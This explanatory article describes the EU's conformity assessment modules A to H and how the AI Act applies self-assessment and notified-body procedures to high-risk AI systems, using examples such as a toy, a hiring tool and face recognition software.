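# EU Conformity Assessment Modules and Self-Assessment under the AI Act

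## The eight modules and the product law behind them

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product meets legal requirements. European Union law offers legislators eight standard procedures, called modules and lettered A to H. Under Module A, the manufacturer checks its own product and declares that it complies. Under Module H, an independent organisation approves and supervises the manufacturer's whole quality system. Legislators choose among the modules when they write rules for toys, lifts, pressure vessels, radio equipment and many other goods. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, follows the same model. It lets the providers (roughly, the developers) of most stand-alone high-risk AI systems assess their own systems by a procedure close to Module A. It also has a procedure close to Module H1 that involves an outside body.

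### How EU product law works

Most EU product laws share a template, the New Legislative Framework (NLF), which rests on two acts of July 2008. Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 deals with accreditation, the official check on the organisations that test and certify products. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) contains model clauses for product laws, including the modules.

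A law on this template states essential requirements, which are results that the product must achieve. For example, a toy for small children must not come apart into pieces that a child can choke on. The law lets the maker decide how to achieve this. Harmonised standards, which the European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request, provide the technical detail. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, products that follow the standard have a presumption of conformity. This means authorities must assume that they meet the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

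Harmonised standards are voluntary. Under recital 11 of the Decision, legislators should word essential requirements precisely enough for an assessor to apply them without a standard. The *Position paper on revision of the NLF* from Orgalim, the association of Europe's technology industries, points out that manufacturers who follow a standard must still assess all the risks of their product, because they cannot otherwise know which requirements apply and which standards fit. For example, following a standard on flammability gives no presumption that a product meets the requirements on toxic paint.

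Before selling a product, the manufacturer analyses the risks, designs and tests the product, and compiles technical documentation from which an authority could later judge it. It follows the module that the law prescribes. If the assessment shows that the product complies, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, a short document that identifies the product and the laws it meets, and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement, not an award from an authority, and by affixing it the manufacturer takes full responsibility for compliance, even where an outside body has tested the product. The reason, according to Recital 21, is that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and so is "best placed" to carry out the assessment.

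Public authorities mostly step in after a product is on sale. Each member state's market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, test products and order a withdrawal or recall, but they check only a small part of the market. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that they checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. Customs checks fell from 203 per million imports in 2022 to 82 in 2024 because the number of shipments grew rapidly. The Commission considers market surveillance insufficient.

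Riskier products must be checked by a notified body before sale. A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private testing company, that a member state has designated to assess products under a particular law and has notified to the Commission. It may not design, make, sell, install or use the products it assesses. The manufacturer can choose a notified body from any member state, and pays it.

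Such a body usually establishes its competence through accreditation, which is the preferred evidence under the Decision. Each member state relies on a single national accreditation body, which operates as a public authority, not as a business, and assesses laboratories, inspectors and certifiers against harmonised standards. A national authority may instead evaluate a candidate itself if it sends documentary proof to the Commission and the other member states, which can then raise objections before the notified body starts work.

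### From the Global Approach to Decision 768/2008/EC

Until the mid-1980s, the European Community tried to write full technical specifications into its directives, one type of product after another, and progress was slow. In 1985, before the modules existed, a Council resolution known as the New Approach confined directives to essential requirements and left the detail to standards. The requirements were now general and the standards voluntary, so an authority in France needed some reason to trust that a machine from Germany complied.

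The Commission responded in 1989 with the Global Approach to certification and testing, which the Council endorsed that December. It proposed one fixed set of assessment procedures for all directives and common criteria for the bodies that would carry them out. Decision 90/683/EEC of December 1990 turned the proposal into the first list of modules. Decision 93/465/EEC replaced it in July 1993 and added rules on the CE marking.

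Decision 768/2008/EC replaced the 1993 text. By then, product laws used key terms in different senses, and their criteria for notified bodies had not ensured consistently high-quality work across the Community. The Decision therefore added common definitions, duties for importers and distributors, and mandatory requirements for notified bodies.

The Decision does not bind manufacturers. It is meant for the EU's own legislators and commits them only politically, because the law cannot oblige a later legislator to use the model clauses (recital 7). A manufacturer has to follow a module only once a sectoral law (a law on a particular kind of product) has adopted it. Sectoral laws may also adjust a module, for instance by requiring more documentation or limiting how long a certificate stays valid, and may depart from the modules altogether if the legislator can justify it.

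Under Article 4, legislators have to choose a module that suits the type of product and matches the nature and degree of its risks, and they should avoid modules that would be too burdensome for those risks. Where they require an outside body, they should consider the manufacturer's need to choose between modules based on product certification and modules based on quality-system audits. Conditions should be lighter for custom-made products and small series. Smaller firms get no general exemption because, according to recital 50, an exemption might suggest that their products are second-rate.

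### Modules A to H

Annex II sets out every module as a sequence of steps. The modules are lettered roughly from least to most demanding, but Module G, the inspection of a single item, can be more intrusive than Module H.

Module A, internal production control, covers design and production, and no outside body takes part. The manufacturer draws up the technical documentation, which must include a risk analysis, drawings, design calculations, test reports and a list of the harmonised standards it has applied, in full or in part. Where it has not applied a standard, it must describe how it met the essential requirement. It then makes sure production matches the documentation, signs the declaration of conformity and keeps the papers for ten years in case an authority asks for them.

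Two variants add a check on the finished goods. In Module A1, every product undergoes one or more tests on specific aspects, such as the noise of a boat engine. In Module A2, an assessor checks samples at random intervals, taking them on site before the goods go on the market.

Module B, EC-type examination (newer laws say "EU-type"), covers only the design. The manufacturer applies to one notified body and declares that it has not applied to another, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. Depending on the sectoral law, the notified body examines a specimen of the complete product, the documentation together with specimens of critical parts, or the documentation alone. If the design passes, the notified body issues a type examination certificate. If it fails, the notified body must refuse with detailed reasons and tell the other notified bodies. Later design changes that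 may affect conformity need additional approval.

A Module B certificate shows that a design is sound, but it gives no assurance about the units produced afterwards. A manufacturer therefore cannot sell a product under Module B alone and must combine it with a production-stage module (C, D, E or F).

Under Module C, the manufacturer ensures that production conforms to the approved type and signs a declaration that it does. The notified body has no further role. Module C1 adds the same product tests as A1, and Module C2 adds the same random checks as A2.

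Under Module D, the manufacturer runs a quality system for production, final inspection and testing, with written procedures, test records and assigned responsibilities. The notified body sends an audit team to the premises, and at least one member must have experience with the technology concerned. If the notified body approves the system, it keeps the system under surveillance through periodic audits and unannounced visits, and the manufacturer has to report planned changes to the notified body. Module E works the same way, except that the quality system covers only final inspection and testing, so the notified body does not audit the manufacturing process.

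Under Module F, the notified body checks the products rather than the quality system. It tests each product, or a random sample from each batch, and issues a certificate of conformity. If a sample fails, the notified body must keep the whole batch off the market.

Modules D, E and F have variants, D1, E1 and F1, for laws that do not use a type examination, so no outside body certifies the design as a separate step. The manufacturer's own technical documentation replaces the approved type, and the notified body uses that documentation to audit the quality system or test the products.

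Module G is for one-off items, such as a pressure vessel for a particular chemical plant. The notified body examines the documentation, tests the product, and then issues a certificate of conformity. This single procedure covers both design and production.

Module H, full quality assurance, also covers both design and production. The notified body approves and supervises the manufacturer's quality system for design, production and final testing, but does not certify each design. A company that brings out many models a year can therefore release new ones without a new application each time. Module H1 limits this freedom by requiring the notified body to also examine each product's design and issue a design examination certificate.

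| Module | Stage | What the notified body does | Resulting document, besides the maker's declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Design and production | Nothing (A1, A2: product tests or checks) | None |
| B | Design | Examines the type | Type examination certificate; no declaration until a production module follows |
| C, after B | Production | Nothing (C1, C2: product tests or checks) | None |
| D, after B | Production | Audits the production quality system | Quality system approval |
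| E, after B | Production | Audits final inspection and testing | Quality system approval |
| F, after B | Production | Tests every product or a sample | Certificate of conformity |
| G | Design and production | Examines and tests the single item | Certificate of conformity |
| H | Design and production | Audits the full quality system (H1: also examines the design) | Quality system approval (H1: also a design examination certificate) |

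For the tests and checks in A1, A2, C1 and C2, the Decision lets manufacturers use an accredited in-house body instead of a notified body. This must be a separate department of the manufacturer's own company that takes no part in designing, making, selling or servicing the products it assesses and works for that company alone. Its staff are still employed by the manufacturer, but a public authority, the national accreditation body, has vetted their competence and their independence from production, a safeguard that the basic Module A lacks.

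The Pressure Equipment Directive, 2014/68/EU, illustrates how legislation uses the modules. It sorts equipment into four categories by hazard. In category I, the manufacturer uses Module A. Category II requires A2, D1 or E1. In category III, the manufacturer can use Module H, or Module B combined with C2, D, E or F. For category IV, the most hazardous, the options are Module G, Module H1, or Module B combined with D or F. A manufacturer may always choose a procedure from a higher category. From category II upwards, it can choose between having its products inspected and having its quality system audited, as Article 4 calls for.

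### An ordinary toy

Toys show how the choice of module can depend on standards as well as on risk. Under Directive 2009/48/EC, the law currently in application, the maker of a painted wooden train for children under three first assesses the hazards, including wheels that come off, a cord, the paint and the way the wood burns. Harmonised standards in the EN 71 series deal with mechanical hazards, flammability and the release of harmful elements such as lead. If published standards cover every relevant safety requirement and the maker applies them in full, it may use Module A, which does not involve a notified body. The maker then tests the train or pays a laboratory to do so, files the reports, signs the declaration and affixes the CE marking.

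If the maker adds a feature that no harmonised standard covers, the Directive requires Module B followed by Module C. The same applies if the maker departs from an existing standard, if the Commission has published the standard's reference with a restriction, or if the maker believes the nature of the toy calls for an outside check. A notified body examines the documentation and specimens and issues a certificate that contains a colour picture of the toy and a list of the tests. The certificate must be reviewed at least every five years. The maker still controls production, and the CE marking on the finished train looks the same as under Module A, because a notified body's number appears beside the marking only when that body takes part in production.

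The outside check in this scheme makes up for a missing standard. A toy maker may check its own product against a detailed European standard for toy safety, but if no such standard exists, someone else has to judge whether the maker's solution is good enough.

Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 will replace the Directive and, according to the law firm MAAK Law, apply from 1 August 2030. The Commission's 2023 proposal for the Regulation kept the division between Module A and Modules B and C. It also gave common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself, the same status as harmonised standards. The Regulation introduces a digital product passport, an electronic record of a toy and its compliance.

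It is unclear whether toy makers do the work that Module A requires. Ashton describes joint checks by customs and market surveillance authorities from April to June 2025 on toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces. Of these products, 55% broke the rules, and laboratory testing found 84% dangerous. The authorities targeted goods with a particular risk, so these figures are weak evidence about toys in general. The rates also don't distinguish makers who assessed their products badly from sellers who never carried out an assessment.

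### The planned revision of the framework

The Commission is revising the framework under the name European Product Act. Its 2026 work programme listed revisions of the NLF, the market surveillance rules and the standardisation rules for the third quarter of that year. According to MAAK Law, the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation on 6 October 2026, and a Commission evaluation published three days later places conformity assessment and market surveillance together in a separate act. MAAK Law records no proposal for that separate act, and the modules of 2008 remain the reference text. A group of member states had asked for this division into two acts in a note to the Council of the EU, and the standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC had asked for it in their paper *European Product Act*.

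The plans for the modules are known only in outline. Cooley's *Proposed revision of EU's New Legislative Framework for CE marked products* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists a revision of conformity assessment processes, stronger oversight of notified bodies and a mandatory digital product passport. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) expects the passport to hold the information that conformity assessment requires, which would change the form of the paperwork in every module, including Module A. A larger issue, from the Commission's 2022 evaluation, is that the present framework concentrates on when a product first goes on the market. A product that is later repaired, refurbished or recycled may need a new assessment, and the modules make little provision for that.

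Common specifications could affect self-assessment more directly. Under a law like the one on toys, which opens Module A only to makers who apply standards covering every requirement, each new common specification could allow self-assessment for more products. Many existing product laws give the Commission no power to adopt common specifications when the standardisation bodies fail to deliver a standard. Ashton reports a political deal of 9 June 2026 that adds this power to a range of these laws for 48 months. The Commission must ask the standardisation bodies first, except as a last resort. Industry associations objected to the proposals because they want industry to keep leading standard-setting. Ashton thinks the Commission could conceivably propose the same power as a permanent clause of the NLF.

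The political pressure, however, comes mainly from cheap imports. Low-value parcels into the EU rose from 1.4 billion in 2022 to about 5.8 billion in 2025. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reports on a draft law that would make online marketplaces liable, charge a fee to pay for market surveillance and centralise enforcement. These measures would strengthen checks after a sale without changing the choice of module. Even a new set of modules would not apply directly to manufacturers if it took the form of the 2008 Decision, because each sectoral law would keep its present procedures until legislators amended it.

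## Internal control: how providers assess most high-risk AI systems themselves

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems. Most of these systems go through internal control, in which the provider checks its own system without a notified body. The provider also decides whether its system is high-risk.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6(1) of the Act concerns AI in regulated products, such as software used in robot-assisted surgery. It applies only if the AI system is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment of the product.

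Article 6(2) concerns stand-alone systems. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, and a system with a listed use is high-risk. Most AI software in these areas has no listed use, so the high-risk rules do not cover it. The Commission can add a use that is at least as risky as those already listed. It does this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block.

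Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by excluding hiring in its terms of service if its advertising promotes the product for hiring. A general-purpose assistant also counts as high-risk if its documents present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently rule out the listed high-risk uses. Having a person make the final decision does not change a system's classification, because the system's purpose stays the same.

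The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in Annex I products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The Act applies to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A system counts as already on the market if the provider had sold the first unit of that type and model by that date. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore be sold to new customers for years without a conformity assessment, as long as its design did not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

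### Which systems fall under internal control

Under Article 43(2), providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III must use internal control. Only point 1, which covers biometrics, has a different rule, which can involve a notified body.

| Point of Annex III | Listed uses |
|---|---|
| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
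| 3. Education | Admissions, marking, deciding a student's level of education, detecting cheating |
| 4. Employment | Recruitment and selection, managing people at work |
| 5. Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance, handling of emergency calls |
| 6. Law enforcement | Predicting who may become a victim or reoffend, polygraphs, judging evidence, profiling in investigations |
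| 7. Migration and borders | Polygraphs, risk assessment of travellers, help with asylum and visa applications, identifying people |
| 8. Justice and democracy | Assisting judges or dispute resolution, influencing elections |

Article 43(2) does not mention standards, so the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own system whether or not a harmonised standard exists and whether or not the provider follows one. It cannot choose the notified-body procedure in Annex VII. A toy maker, by contrast, has to go to a notified body if there is no suitable harmonised standard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) predicts that the vast majority of Annex III systems will go through internal control.

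The one exception is a system that has a listed use and also falls under a product law in Section A of Annex I. Its provider follows the procedure in that law. The Commission can also change the general rule under Article 43(6) by extending all or part of the Annex VII procedure to points 2 to 8. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

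### The three checks in Annex VI

The procedure is short. *Annex VI*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has four numbered points, and the first only introduces the other three.

First, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. The system consists of written policies, procedures and instructions covering areas such as design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests checks based on ISO 9001, a general quality management standard, such as whether top management has issued a formal quality policy, whether the company controls its documents and whether it conducts periodic internal audits. Small and medium-sized firms may set up a simplified system, and banks can meet most of Article 17 by following the governance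 rules in financial law.

Second, the provider examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. These cover risk management, data, documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, and security.

Third, the provider verifies that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the system after launch are consistent with the documentation. For example, if the documentation describes a test on data from five countries, the provider must have run that test.

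Annex VI requires a quality management system, which Module A does not. But unlike Modules D, E and H, it does not provide for an outside body to approve or periodically audit that system, and it sets no interval for the provider to repeat its own checks.

### Example: a tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a small software company develops a tool that scores applications for warehouse jobs and shows recruiters a ranked list. Recruitment is a listed use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. The company has to collect evidence under each article below. The Act leaves the details to the provider, so the right-hand column shows one way to do it.

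| Article | Requirement | Evidence for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks, including those from foreseeable misuse | A risk file on, for example, low scores for people with career breaks and recruiters who reject everyone below a cut-off |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | A record of where the training applications came from and who labelled them, and a comparison of scores by sex and age |
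| 11 | Keep technical documentation from which an authority can judge compliance | The complete file, on a simplified form if the company prefers |
| 12 | Record events automatically | Logs of each ranking, with the time and the software version |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions | A manual that states the tool's accuracy, its limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups |
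| 14 | Allow people to oversee the system | A screen that explains each score and lets the recruiter override it, with a warning against over-reliance |
| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Error rates, and tests on CVs with hidden text written to raise the score |

The company must choose its metrics and thresholds before it tests the tool, but these articles set no pass mark. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable", and Article 15 requires accuracy to be "appropriate". If the tool gives women slightly lower scores than men with similar experience, the company must decide how large a gap it can justify. A detailed standard could help with such decisions, but by October 2026 only one of the planned harmonised standards, on quality management systems, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated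 that month.

The company also writes down who approves each new version, how it handles complaints and how it will collect data from customers after launch. If it finds that the documentation, the quality management system and its actual practice meet the requirements, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which can be digital for an online tool.

Before launch, the company registers itself and the tool in an EU database. The entry for a hiring tool is public. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control systems go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Companies register critical infrastructure systems in national registers.

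No authority has to read the technical documentation before the tool goes on sale. Customers receive the instructions for use. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. Any importer must check that the assessment has taken place and that the documentation exists, but does not repeat the tests. An employer that uses the tool on its own staff, for example to fill a vacancy internally, must tell them and their representatives beforehand.

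The company must keep the technical documentation, the quality management records and the declaration for ten years after launch, and must provide them to a competent authority that makes a reasoned request. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body investigating discrimination, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the company if necessary. These bodies also keep any powers they have under other laws to ask the company directly. Articles 21 and 77, which set out these rights of access, do not give a rejected applicant any such right.

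The authority can also request logs under the company's control, but the company is only required to keep them for six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If an applicant complained a year after a rejection, the authority could still study how the company had tested the tool, but the record of that applicant's ranking might be gone.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Software changes after launch, so a single assessment cannot establish that it will always comply. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes three mechanisms that together govern such changes: the initial assessment, post-market monitoring and the assessment of substantial modifications. Monitoring should reveal problems that arise in use. A provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

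Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose, according to the definition in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

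Changing the hiring tool's colour scheme would not require a new assessment. Replacing the underlying language model probably would if the company had not planned for it, because the earlier results on accuracy and bias might no longer hold. Selling the tool for promotion decisions would probably also require a new assessment, since this is a new purpose.

A special rule applies to systems that continue to learn in use. If the company has described in its original documentation how the tool will retrain itself on new applications, and how its performance may change as a result, these changes are not substantial modifications. This gives a provider a reason to plan for a wide range of changes at the start. The provider must still assess those changes in advance, but does so itself.

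The duty can also pass to a customer. If an employer makes a substantial modification to the tool, Article 25 makes the employer the provider of the modified system, and the employer must carry out its own conformity assessment. The original company must then supply documentation, information about known failures and technical access for testing.

### Deciding that a listed system is not high-risk

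A provider can avoid the whole procedure if it concludes that its system, although it has a listed use, poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(3) allows this if at least one of four conditions applies:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
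- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that is relevant to a listed use.

In recruitment, a program that only converts CVs into a common file format might meet the first condition. The ranking tool cannot use the exemption because scoring applicants is profiling, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a commentator who thinks the profiling rule "matters enormously" for HR systems and credit decisions.

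The draft guidelines are also meant to stop providers from gaining the exemption by splitting a product into parts. If several components together influence a decision about a person, the European Commission treats them as one system, even if some of them would qualify for the exemption separately. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself qualify a system for the exemption. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the software's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

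The objection to Article 6(3) is that the provider decides whether its own system is exempt before the assessment begins, and has a financial interest in the answer. A mistaken exemption also has larger consequences than a mistake during internal control. A provider that wrongly passes its own system should at least have test results and a risk file that an authority can examine, but one that wrongly claims the exemption may never have tested for bias.

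Before launch, a provider that claims its system is exempt from high-risk classification must document its assessment and, under Article 49(2), register itself and the system in the EU database. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that the document must set out why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not perform profiling. National authorities can ask to see the document, but the provider does not need their approval.

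The Digital Omnibus kept the duty to register but shortened the entry. It deleted from Annex VIII the short summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available. The provider must still name the condition it relies on. In recital 22, the European Parliament and Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and describe the shorter entry as more proportionate for systems that do not pose a significant risk.

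However, this reasoning depends on the provider having classified its system correctly, which is what an outsider would want to check. Authorities lose little information because they can still request the full assessment, although the entry no longer shows whether the system is on sale in their country. Journalists, trade unions and applicants lose more, because they can see that a provider has claimed the exemption but not why.

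Nobody yet knows how often providers will use Article 6(3), or how often they will apply it wrongly, because the classification rules do not apply until December 2027. If concrete and reliable evidence shows that one of the four conditions weakens protection, Article 6(7) requires the Commission to delete that condition.

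## When an outside body takes part: biometrics and AI in regulated products

Notified bodies can take part in assessing two groups of high-risk AI systems: biometric systems, and AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act sets out its own procedure for biometric systems in Annex VII. For products, it relies on the procedure in the law that covers the product and adds checks on the AI.

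### Biometric systems and the missing standards

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a railway station against a database; biometric categorisation, which sorts people by sensitive traits; and emotion recognition, which infers feelings from, for example, a face or voice. The Act bans some of these uses and treats the others as high-risk.

Article 43(1) works much like the rule for toys. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body under Annex VII. Annex VII is compulsory if neither standards nor common specifications exist, if the provider has applied a standard only in part or not at all, or if it has not applied the common specifications that replace a missing standard. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the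 provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part.

The relevant standards cover Articles 8 to 15, on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. According to the European Parliament, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

The only harmonised standard available so far is EN 18286, on quality management. The standardisation bodies published it in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). A provider that follows it is now presumed to conform to the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers.

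However, EN 18286 does not let biometric providers use internal control. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links the standard to Article 17, but the choice in Article 43(1) depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15. If no such standards or common specifications appear by 2 December 2027, when the rules start to apply, every provider that launches a new high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessment.

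A provider can normally choose any notified body. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, however, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions. In the member states, this is the data protection authority or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. For EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor. The same authority therefore assesses a police face recognition system before use and supervises it afterwards.

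### The Annex VII procedure

Suppose a company sells face recognition software that helps stadiums spot banned visitors. It applies to one notified body and declares that it has not applied to another. The application describes the quality management system, lists every AI system it covers and includes the technical documentation for each. The notified body assesses whether the quality management system meets Article 17 and gives reasons for its decision. If the company plans to change the approved quality management system, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether a new assessment is needed.

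The company also applies to have the software's technical documentation examined. The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires it, remotely if appropriate. It could check, for example, whether the training photographs include enough older people. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the company's tests do not satisfy it.

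The notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary to assess conformity and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must give reasons for requesting access, and intellectual property and trade secret laws still apply.

If the software meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. If not, it must refuse and explain why. If the problem is the training data, the company has to retrain the software before reapplying. A certificate for an Annex III system is valid for up to four years and can be renewed after a reassessment.

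The notified body then audits the quality management system periodically. It may visit the premises where the company designs and tests its software, and may run new tests on software it has already certified. The company must report any change that could affect the software's compliance or intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new conformity assessment.

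*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) finds that Annex VII largely mirrors Module H1. Both combine approval of a quality system with an examination of each design. Annex VII adds AI-specific rules on training data, model access and retraining, but it is less detailed on inspections. Module H1 expressly allows unannounced visits and requires an auditor with experience of the product field, while Annex VII provides only for periodic audits and leaves staff competence to the Act's general rules on notified bodies.

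### AI in regulated products

The Digital Omnibus narrowed the range of AI in Annex I products that counts as high-risk. AI used solely for convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product's AI is also not high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment only because of risks that do not affect health or safety, such as radio interference.

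For high-risk AI in a product under a Section A law, Article 43(3) requires the provider to follow that law's procedure, which must now also cover Articles 8 to 15. Many online copies of the Act still lack the important changes to Article 43(3) that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026.

The earlier version applied only the parts of Annex VII on examining documentation, testing, access to data and models, and retraining. The new version keeps these and adds the audit and continuing surveillance of the quality management system. If the product law already requires a quality system, the provider can build the AI elements into that system. The provisions of Annex VII on a separate AI certificate do not apply.

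The new text also states that if the product law does not require a procedure with a notified body, a maker need not choose one merely because its product contains high-risk AI. But where a product law, like the one on toys, makes self-assessment conditional on applying harmonised standards, the maker may self-assess only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

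Suppose a toy maker sells an electric ride-on car with a camera and AI that brakes in front of obstacles. The AI is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. If the car had no AI and harmonised standards covered every toy safety requirement, the maker would use Module A. To use Module A for the car with AI, the maker also needs standards or common specifications for the AI requirements. If these are still missing when the rules for products start to apply in August 2028, the maker will have to use Module B followed by Module C. The notified body would then examine the AI's documentation as well as the toy, could ask for tests of the brakes in poor light, and would audit the maker's quality management system. Once suitable AI standards exist, a maker who applies them in full can return to Module A.

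Until then, this maker needs a notified body only because of the AI, which fits poorly with the new statement that AI alone creates no such duty. Recital 20 suggests reading the two rules together so that a maker can still rely on standards, but only if they cover both the product law and the AI Act. The quality audit presents a second difficulty. Annex VII assigns it to a notified body, but Module A does not involve one, and Article 43(3) does not explain who would audit a maker that uses Module A.

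It was also uncertain whether such a toy contains high-risk AI. Read literally, Article 6(1) excludes it because the maker can avoid a third-party assessment by applying standards. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading, arguing that it would make the condition about AI standards in Article 43(3) pointless, since no high-risk system would ever fall under it. The final Omnibus supports their view because it keeps the condition and treats high-risk AI as compatible with a procedure based on standards.

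### What a map of the procedures revealed

Jacobs and colleagues work at Germany's national accreditation body, though the article gives their own views. They built a large table from the AI Act and the Section A laws, with assessment procedures in the rows and product categories in the columns. A cross marks each procedure available for a category, and numbers show which modules belong together and which are alternatives.

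Every module from A to H is available for at least some products. Module H1, the one most similar to Annex VII, appears only in the laws on lifts and cableways. The two laws on medical devices have their own procedures instead of the standard modules. Some of the combinations below, taken from this mapping, include no audit of the manufacturer's quality system.

| Product | Procedures with a notified body | Of these, without a quality audit under the product law |
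|---|---|---|
| Toys not fully covered by standards | B + C | B + C |
| Radio equipment not fully covered by standards, for requirements such as use of the radio spectrum | B + C, or H | B + C |
| Protective equipment against the gravest risks, made in series | B + C2, or B + D | B + C2 |
| Gas appliances made in series | B with C2, D, E or F | B + C2, B + F |
| Parts of cableways | B + D, B + F, G, or H1 | B + F, G |

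The missing audits matter because, as Jacobs and colleagues argue, a single inspection cannot establish whether some AI systems comply. A system that continues to learn may get worse or more biased after the inspection, and a black-box system's behaviour is hard to predict from tests. An assessor therefore also needs to know how the company monitors its system and responds to problems. This argument is strongest for systems that change in use. Thorough product tests can reveal much more about a fixed model with a narrow task, such as detecting an obstacle.

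Under the original Article 43(3), a maker using Modules B and C had its AI documentation examined, but no outside body had to audit its quality management. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal added the audit but deleted the documentation checks and the powers to test. Jacobs and colleagues, who wrote before the final text, warned that this would create the opposite problem. Under Module H, which focuses on the quality system, a notified body could have approved the company without examining the AI itself. The final Regulation fixes both problems by requiring both kinds of check, at least where a notified body takes part.

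It did not change how AI in products becomes high-risk. This still depends on whether an older product law requires a third-party assessment, and most of those laws were not written with AI in mind. If legislators once judged a simple product safe enough for Module A, AI that controls a safety function in it is not covered by the high-risk rules, even if the AI adds new dangers. The approach does prevent duplicate assessments, which was the Commission's aim since its 2020 white paper on AI. But according to Recital 64 of the AI Act, AI can create risks that the product laws do not address.

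Most custom-made medical devices, which are made for a particular patient on a written prescription, need no notified body under the Medical Devices Regulation, even if they belong to a high-risk class. The exception is custom-made implants in class III, the highest class. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software that supports decisions on diagnosis or treatment where an error could cause death. Because this software needs no third-party assessment, its AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1), so the AI Act's requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy do not apply, although medical device law still does. Jacobs and colleagues call for an urgent correction, but the final Omnibus contains none.

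### Machinery and medical devices

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, dealt with part of this problem. It requires a notified body to assess machine-learning components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machinery that contains them. AI in such machines was therefore high-risk under the AI Act, regardless of the machine's traditional hazards.

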